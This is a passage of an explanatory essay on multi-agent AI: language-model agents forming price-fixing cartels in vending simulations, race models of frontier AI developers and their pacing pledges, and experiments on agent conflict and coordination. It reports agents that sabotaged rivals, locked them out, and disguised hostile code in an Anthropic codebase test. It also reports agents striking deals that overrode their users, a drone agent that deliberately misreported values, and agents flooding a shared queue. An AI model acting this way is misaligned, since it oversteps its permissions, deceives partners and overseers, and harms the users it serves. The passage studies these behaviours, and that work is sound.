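Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents colluded much more readily. Three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price and competed for customers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they had no direct channel, they watched a public board of listings and matched one another's prices to the penny.

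Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because shops that sell the same thing at cost also charge the same price. Anthropic's account doesn't include the margins or the number of runs. Anthropic attributes the matching prices to correlated choice, which weakens competition between agents built on the same model. The same tendency can also destroy cooperation. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all defected at the same time.

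Sellers can also avoid competition by splitting up the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models began to specialise in different products without communicating directly. Each customer then had fewer sellers to choose from, even if the firms never charged the same price.

### Cartels between vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which competing agents manage vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. The agents can email one another, and the aim is to finish with as much money as possible. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. "My pricing coordination worked!" it wrote, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize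 Profits*.

Later models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that only Claude Fable 5 proposed price collusion in a contest of three models. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

In July, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew that their competitors were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which, according to TechFeed. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 proposed or joined several schemes and broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. TechRepublic's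 *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break American law, but later suggested price floors.

Cartels between people also often fall apart because each member gains by cheating. This incentive gave the simulated customers some protection. The agents had gone well beyond tacit collusion, since managers who exchanged the same emails would be making an illegal agreement and leaving written proof of it.

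### Who pays

In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, going from the competitive price to the monopoly price makes each unit about 30% more expensive, and people buy over a fifth less. For every hundred potential buyers, the two sellers together gain about 23 per period. The buyers lose about 39, using the standard measure of how much a purchase is worth to them beyond its price. Ordinary competition is a feasible alternative, but only the buyers would be better off under it.

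The owners may not have wanted high prices. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, and it answered that it would not. Several merchants could each receive that assurance, use the model in good faith, and still overcharge their customers. The harm is then unintended, but the owners have no reason to look for it and some reason not to, because they benefit from it, as Tucker's two robbers do if both stay silent. If an owner chooses a program because it keeps competitors' prices up, high prices are a goal and the harm is intended.

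### The law and the RealPage case

American law forbids agreements to fix prices, but not high prices as such. The Sherman Act, the main statute, requires a "contract, combination, or conspiracy", and the Supreme Court said in 1993 that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. European law also requires an agreement or concerted practice between firms. A practical reason for this requirement is that a judge can order competitors to stop meeting, but can hardly order a shop to ignore its competitors' prices.

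Calvano and colleagues note that authorities have also been lenient because tacit collusion seemed hard for people to achieve. That reason is weaker if programs can do it easily. But programs are easier to investigate than managers. An authority could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a copy of the market, with forced price cuts like those in the experiment.

A firm can't count on blaming its software. In a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, senior US Justice Department official Daniel Glad said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." But he was describing what prosecutors expect of firms, and his remark didn't make tacit collusion illegal. Courts have also largely not tested whether emails between two firms' agents count as an agreement between the firms.

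Algorithms can also help sellers collude in ways that raise no new legal problem, as Calvano and colleagues argue in a separate article on policy. RealPage, a Texas company, sold software that recommended rents to landlords. Many landlords gave it private information about their leases, which it used in its advice to their competitors. The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added some large landlords. Because the landlords had chosen a shared tool and supplied it with their data, prosecutors could point to contracts and correspondence, whereas two Q-learning programs leave no such evidence.

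RealPage denied wrongdoing, but in November 2025 it agreed to a proposed settlement under which its software would stop using competitors' current private data to set rents. It could still train its models on private data at least a year old. A monitor would check that RealPage complied.

Using the same software is not automatically illegal. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing program. The plaintiffs did not allege that the program passed one hotel's confidential data to another. Some states have tightened their rules since then. New York banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressuring another business to follow the algorithm's recommendations. The law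 defines such algorithms broadly enough that it might cover a language model that two shops consult about each other's prices. But it requires an agreement or pressure, so it would probably not apply to two shops whose programs had separately learned not to undercut each other.

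## Competition between AI developers that say they want to slow down

The law that stops landlords from agreeing on rents could also stop AI developers from agreeing to build more slowly. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this kind of coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and warned that some forms of it would be "legally challenging" without government support. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few others build the most capable AI systems, known in the industry as the frontier. Leaders at several of these companies say they would accept a slower pace if the others did, but that a company that slowed alone would only lose its place to a rival.

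Taken literally, the companies' statements describe a stag hunt. If a company would rather keep going while its rivals wait, it is in the cap game instead, and assurances won't help. Sceptics suspect that the companies like racing and use one another as an excuse. Unlike the loss of the cod, the worst harm in this case is still a prediction, so much of the debate rests on models and stories about what might happen.

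### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

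A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knowing both teams' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − *D* to the second team, because that is its chance of building an AI that works. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* − *se*, where *e* is enmity. Overtaking is therefore better for the second team whenever *se* is greater than *D*, or equivalently when *s* is greater than *D*/*e*. The leader stays ahead by choosing the highest safety at which the second team gains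 nothing by overtaking, which is *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which is no better for it than letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the second team could win with a safety of just under 0.6, which it would prefer to the 0.4 it would get by losing (0.8 × 0.5).

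Both teams would do much better if they both chose complete safety. The leader would still win and would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the second team would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the second team could then cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and get nearly 0.8, so somebody would have to enforce an agreement to choose complete safety. If enmity were only 0.1, the second team would get 0.9 by letting the leader win and would have no reason to overtake. When two teams know each other's strength, the race is dangerous only if enmity is larger than the lead.

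Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV. Small leads are dangerous in the model unless the companies care little about which of them wins. But nobody knows how to convert months into units of *D*, so we can't use the formula to estimate the real risk.

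Armstrong and colleagues also assume that precautions only slow a team down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that precautions can help a company compete. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that a responsible practice was why they chose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It works better for a company in the lead, but he concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field.

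### Why knowing more can raise the risk

The chance of disaster can fall when teams know less about who is ahead. The table gives that chance under three assumptions, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and the "range", and a wider range makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
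|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, range 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, range 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, range 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5, range 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the top row, two teams that know nothing each have an even chance of winning. If one cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.5 more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But half the time it would have won anyway, and winning those times with slightly less safety lowers its expected payoff by the same amount, so it has no reason to cut.

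When both teams' capabilities are public, the teams respond to the actual gap between them. A lead of 0.1 lowers safety to 0.2, while a lead of 0.6 allows complete safety. Because safety can't go above 1, races with large leads don't make up for close ones. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak teams, which are careless because they seldom win and so seldom face the consequences.

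AI companies may still have good reason to share some information with one another. The teams in the model can't make agreements, but companies that did would need to see whether the others were complying. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Their three cases also vary only what teams know about capability, not what they know about rivals' precautions.

### Competition that never ends

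The race in this model ends once somebody wins, but in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander described competition that has no end. He imagined a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before counting pollution. Waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so each ends up earning nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who switches his off earns $999, and the others each lose $1. More farmers copy him until the lake is polluted again.

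Alexander saw the same steps in arms races, education and politics. Competition rewards one thing, and somebody gets ahead by sacrificing another thing people value. The rest have to copy or fail. Once they have all copied, nobody is ahead and everyone has lost what they sacrificed. The process then repeats with something else. He thought that spare resources, physical limits, competitors' need to please people, and coordination had held this back so far. He feared that technology would weaken all of these except coordination.

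Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, replied in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) that competition this fierce is rare. He argued that most people and firms have some slack, and that much of what such competition would destroy still exists after thousands of years. That seems right about history, but it is less reassuring about AI developers, who have plenty of money but can lose a lead of a few months through one cautious decision.

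In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch applied the idea to firms that use AI. He imagined software that gives managers such good advice that companies let it do the managing. Companies that automate more beat those that automate less, and soon automated firms trade mainly with one another, in what Critch called a production web. Customers and shareholders do well at first. But the firms become too fast and complicated for anyone to follow, and a board that slows its firm down loses to one that doesn't. Eventually the web uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. No company has to intend this, and replacing any one of them would not change the result.

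Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their users want, questioned this in the discussion below Critch's essay. He argued that if each AI really served its owner, it would warn them where things were heading and help them protect themselves, so the story needs AI systems that are already failing the people they work for. The objection is a good one, but loyal advisers alone would not get Bill and Rose out of the cap game. The advisers would also need a way to bind their owners to a deal, and nobody has yet shown that they would find one in time.

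*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry to governments and culture, and argues that people could permanently lose control even if no AI system rebels. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, people lose the influence that came from being needed. As each institution becomes less responsive to people, the others become harder to correct, since companies that no longer depend on workers can lobby governments that no longer depend on taxpayers.

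Pensioners do no paid work, yet laws and votes protect their income, and the same might be true for everyone if machines did all the work. But working people have always supported that protection, and it might be weaker without them. Some states that live on oil money and need little from their citizens have treated them badly, while others, such as Norway, have not. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, which suggests that people would need to secure their rights before losing their bargaining power.

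If Critch and Kulveit are right, a slower race between developers would allow more time but would not remove the pressure to automate. Slowing down could also be much harder than it looks from inside one company, because AI developers' customers compete with each other too.

### Promises and pledges

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the rule in the race model, where a small lead allows only a little safety. A company might adopt such a policy whether it disliked or enjoyed racing.

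In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research if necessary, but they did not ask for a pause. Their reason was that every company and country faced pressure not to slow down on its own. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but they didn't all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

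Amodei's September essay went further and gave two new reasons for slowing down, the growing use of AI to build better AI and the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. He proposed first that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, then that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and finally that governments seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but the other two required agreement from others.

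*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back releases instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release protects the public from that model but doesn't necessarily slow the race, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

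Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive of an industry-wide slowdown. He implied that it wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

President Trump refused outright, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Both reactions appear in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese suspicion had some basis, since Amodei wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China while asking it to cooperate. The two governments seem to be in something like the security dilemma of 1914, in which one side's precaution looks to the other like an attempt to get ahead.

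On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and these terms deal with how a company checks its work without limiting how fast it builds.

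### Who slowed down

At least one developer has slowed down alone, so the strongest version of the claim, that none will, is false. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face attack. That month the commentator M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noticed that the frontier seemed to have paused without any formal agreement. In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. It later said this had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

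However, OpenAI had its own reasons to stop. A company whose agents have just broken into another company risks lawsuits or worse if it carries on, whatever its rivals do. These pauses show that a developer will slow down when its own systems frighten it, but not that it will do so for everyone's sake.

Anthropic's delay in the autumn is better evidence because, according to Amodei, no particular incident prompted it. He announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees will follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller experiments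 continued, which will make up for part of the delay.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Six weeks is short compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. WSOC-TV reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would have produced as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

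Its rivals did not obviously follow. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals met comparable standards. Its main metric would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and it promised to publish its own figures over time.

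In the race model, publishing as promised could help if the companies have only moderate enmity and hurt if each dreads the others' success. When companies that knew only their own strength learn everyone's, the chance of disaster falls from 56% to 42% in the first case (the top row of the table) but rises from 33% to 42% in the second (the third row). Rivals might not learn very much from OpenAI's numbers, though. Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs, and outsiders can't check the numbers, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

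Diario TI also points out that OpenAI didn't say who would verify the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. Amodei's plan relies on legislation, which would change the payoffs, but Congress would have to pass it, and Trump has shown little interest in a slowdown.

### Reluctance or excuse?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) observes that the call to slow down came from the company that was winning, shortly before it sold shares to the public. A slowdown benefits the company in the lead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, adds that rules only large companies can afford to follow would keep newcomers out. Both points make Amodei's word weaker evidence, but they don't show that he is insincere, since a person can believe in a rule that also benefits him.

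*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, argues that no outsider can confirm the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and decides when the work is good enough to begin. The company had already told investors on 26 October that it had put off pretraining by more than a month. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. But it points to Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, which would not require Anthropic to slow down as long as one rival refused.

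Competition is only one of the reasons Amodei gives for not stopping AI development. He calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that was binding on everyone. If he would, rivals are the obstacle to stopping, but if he wouldn't, he wants development to continue at a slower pace, and other companies' behaviour can't excuse all of his own.

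A company's actions when it has a comfortable lead reveal more than its statements. In the race model, a team that fears disaster uses a lead to work on safety, whereas a team that likes winning would try to extend it. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. This is the year's best evidence of reluctance to race, and it is hard to explain as publicity because he didn't publicly defend the decision until months later. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew how much Anthropic used the model in its own research during that time.

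A company that uses its rivals as an excuse for not slowing down should also dislike anything that removes the excuse. It would favour promises that nobody can check, oppose laws that bind its competitors as well as itself, and find a new reason to hurry once the others had slowed. Anthropic's support for a binding law counts against the sceptics, although the law would not constrain the company unless it passed. A more practical test is how much access companies give to evaluators. thezvi reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. That reason is believable, but a company unwilling to be checked would also give it.

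Investors, at least, do not seem to be forcing developers to hurry. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is little evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but there was no sign of the fall in share price that a company might fear.

Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the safety work by January. Starting on time wouldn't show whether he sincerely wants to slow down. A long extension while OpenAI and Google kept training would be strong evidence that he does, because it would put his company at a serious disadvantage.

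## Claude agents given conflicting instructions in one codebase

In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, three copies of one of its Claude models began without knowing that the others existed. Each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and a fourth machine ran the server side of a Python program. One copy had instructions to rewrite that program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers made 120 runs with each model.

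### From an unexplained change to sabotage

Suppose the Rust agent installs its new version and later finds a TypeScript version running instead. A fault or a colleague with a different instruction could explain the change, but every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that someone was obstructing it on purpose.

The agents then protected their own work and attacked the other agents' work. Anthropic published excerpts from several runs, in which the agents used similar methods. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised hostile code as harmless or as another agent's work. Each attack gave its target more reason to believe it had an enemy, which led to further attacks.

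Some agents knew what they were doing. One running on Mythos Preview considered locking the others out, which it called "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed locking them out against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. The sabotage was deliberate, but only to finish an ordinary programming job, and none of the three instructions asked for it.

### Force, withdrawal or truce

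Some runs ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Others ended when all but one agent gave up, or when all three agreed to a truce. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were still going after four hours. Anthropic says this happened because these models repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled most runs within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, and Sonnet 5 had the next highest share of truces.

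In the better endings, an agent worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and no hostile intent. The agents apologised in notes attached to the code, removed their hostile programs and asked for a human to step in. "My peers have behaved with integrity," wrote one Opus 4.8 agent. "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." (A daemon is a program that runs in the background.)

The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some of its truces, one agent had first locked the others out and only later let them back in. The same happened with Mythos Preview. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can resort to force sooner. A truce reached after a lockout is also weaker evidence of goodwill than one reached before any lockout, because the agent that has beaten its rivals negotiates from a strong position.

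Several groups of Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare how well the program ran in each language and to keep the winner. In one run, the Rust agent expected Rust to win and reminded itself in its private reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the tasks their users had set.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the site yage.ai, objects that the agents made a deal without consulting their users, and two of the three users lost what they had asked for. The agents should have consulted them, but the three users had asked for one program in three different languages, so at least two would probably have been disappointed anyway. The deal took away their chance to settle the matter themselves, which might have taken a few minutes. An agent could have done better by stopping at the first unexplained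 change to ask about it.

The commentary also points out that the researchers built in both the conflicting tasks and the administrator powers that made lockouts possible. The two rarely occur together in ordinary use, so the experiment can show how such a conflict unfolds but not how often one will start. Anthropic says something it had seen in real use inspired the design, but does not describe the case. All the agents were Claude models, and Anthropic released no code or formal paper that would make the test easy to repeat. Nobody outside the company seems to have published a replication.

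### Correlated choice

Anthropic's other experiments show how similar the agents' decisions can be. When 30 agents on the same model started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on shared code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing exercise with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Copies of a model lack the differences in upbringing, training and mood that exist between two people with the same job. They differ only in what they have read during the task and in the software around them, and even those may be the same when the task starts.

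Agents can do harm by duplicating each other's repairs. In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 copies of Opus 4.6 had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. The project took two weeks and cost about $20,000, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026). The work went well while there were many separate faults, because each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which is one enormous task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, according to Anthropic's account. This was miscoordination, because nobody had given the agents conflicting goals.

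A queue for computing jobs failed more severely when Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

An agent can benefit from asking often if the others don't. Suppose ten agents share a queue that picks one request a minute at random. If nine ask once a minute and the tenth asks 30 times a second, the tenth sends 1,800 of the 1,809 requests and gets nearly every slot. If the other nine do the same, each agent gets a tenth of the slots again, but the queue has to handle 18,000 requests a minute instead of 10. Some people would probably be too patient or too lazy to ask that often. Identical agents are likely to think of it together, and a small lapse in judgement then overloads the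 whole system. A limit on requests per agent would prevent this, much as a price limit would have stopped the two Amazon booksellers.

Copies are also poor at catching one another's mistakes, because three reviewers that always miss the same bugs are no better than one. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson therefore argues that a program that monitors agents should always run on a different model from the agents, ideally one from a different family. Writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, he warns that something in a shared environment could make many agents misbehave at once, even if none of them had a harmful goal beforehand.

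In theory, similarity could help, as it might have helped Bill and Rose. But Anthropic's agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma were about as similar as players can be and could talk to each other, and their similarity led them to make the same choice, which was to defect. This lowered their total reward. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude, but still to vary less than people would.

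### A decisive fact that one member knows

Four managers are choosing between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know three good things about Ann and one about Ben. Only one manager knows that Ann lied about having her last job. Anyone with all the facts would choose Ben, but if the managers mostly discuss what they all know, they will choose Ann. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile, and human groups often make the wrong choice in it. Members either never mention a fact that only they know, or mention it and drop it once the others seem to agree.

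Anthropic gave groups of four agents such problems about hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 trials for each model. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right in about 85% of trials, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%. Those other groups did worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss because the facts they shared favoured the wrong option, so discussion gave them false confidence.

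Making agents more willing to believe a claim that only one agent makes would not be a safe remedy, because that agent may be lying. In another Anthropic test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Newer models were better at noticing when that scout contradicted the others. An agent that trusted every report would do badly on this test, but discounting whatever the majority disputed would make it do badly on the hidden profiles.

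Describing one agent as an expert can lead other agents to reject a correct answer, just as a majority can. Huang and colleagues passed a medical case along a chain of five agents. The second proposed the treatment that clinical guidelines recommended, and the third, playing a senior doctor with strong biases, proposed a worse one. When the instructions to the last two agents described this doctor as highly experienced, the final plan was wrong in all ten runs, even though the instructions also included a warning that authorities can be mistaken. The final plan was right in all ten runs without that description.

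Their test of majority pressure is less convincing. Ten agents judged a false news story, and another agent summarized their views. Seven of the ten relied on popular outlets that carried the story, and three checked specialist sources. The final verdict was wrong in six of ten runs, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to conformity. But in four of those six runs, more agents had called the story false than true, so the summarizing agent wasn't following a majority, though prestigious sources may have misled it.

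### Shared computers, unpopular chores and false reports

Huang and colleagues also tested agents that could gain by acting against the group's interest. Five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power, and each could request between 2 and 8 units per round. If the total exceeded 20, the server divided every request by the square of the total's ratio to 20, so a total of 40 left each agent with a quarter of what it had requested.

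| Requests | What each agent gets |
|---|---|
| All five ask for 4 | 4 |
| One asks for 8, four ask for 4 | 5.6 for the one, 2.8 for the others |
| All five ask for 8 | 2 |

An agent gets the most computing power by asking for 8, whatever the others do, so this is the cap game with five players. Some agents kept their requests high and waited for the others to cut back. Telling the agents to put the server's limit ahead of their own results reduced the waste but did not end it.

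A similar problem arose with unpopular tasks. Three agents had five rounds to divide up three steps of a project, and the project failed if any step went unclaimed. When two of the steps paid very badly for the time they took, all three runs failed, even though the agents knew the rule. In one of the conditions with less uneven pay, all three runs succeeded.

In an exploration game, one drone could see the whole map and had to tell its partner what each spot was worth. Its instructions put the team's score first and its own second. It misreported values in all eight runs, getting an average of 56% of them wrong. Typically, it understated the value of a good spot and overstated that of a mediocre one so that its partner would leave the good one alone.

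In another test, three agents competed for time on one processor. Each needed ten hours, but only 20 hours were cheap enough for them to afford. An agent that had finished one stage of its work could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the first agent moved the third ahead of the second. When this move was free, the first and third agents tended to finish their work while the second did not. Huang and colleagues call this monopolisation. It was unfair to the second agent, but 20 hours was not enough for all three. If the agents had taken turns in the original order, the cheap hours would have run out after everyone's first stage, and none of them could have afforded to finish.

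Harm could also arise without any conflict of interest. GPT-4o asked for clarification when a user directly made an ambiguous travel or trading request, but it never asked when Huang and colleagues put it into a chain of agents. One planner picked a town called Springfield without checking which one the user meant, and the later agents had no way of knowing there had been a choice. The traveller could have ended up in the wrong state even though each agent did its own job.

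Most of these tests had three to ten runs per condition and used models that were old by 2026, so the exact rates mean little. The tests also did not produce every feared behaviour. In one, an agent tried to get a secret number to a partner without a censor noticing, but the two had not agreed on a code beforehand and the attempt failed in all ten runs.

### A separate agent for each user

The closest thing to a follow-up of the turf war is *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which compared a single coordinator agent serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. It tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Qwen family. The study isn't fully independent of Anthropic, since Lampinen works there and the other two took part in its fellowship programme. It studied milder conflicts than the turf war, the kind that arise when people's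 plans overlap and a compromise is possible.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for overnight AI jobs that was too small for all of them. In a second, four programmers needed changes tested and merged before a release. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a full clinic, which meant moving someone else's routine visit. The table shows how close the two Claude models came to the best possible result, when the team's agents could message one another:

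| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the budget test, teams that could not message one another managed only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Larger teams often stalled. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen.

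Opus 5 agents never shut down or shrank another user's job without consent, and Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs. The GPT and Qwen agents did so roughly four to seven times per run, yet runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Using the budget well required cutting less important jobs, and agents that waited for permission used it poorly. Such interference therefore isn't always a sign that a group is failing, though it may be bad for the user whose job is cut.

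A fourth setting involved group meals and trips. One user made a request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but it arrived early enough to be considered in only 47% to 67% of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. Letting only a designated leader check out made almost no difference.

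At the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), probably in part because they could still read shared patient notes. Agents often had every fact they needed but booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving someone's routine visit. With firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives, the Opus 5 team's success rose to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Separate agents therefore don't necessarily do worse than a coordinator, though it helps a great deal if someone has already decided whose needs come first.

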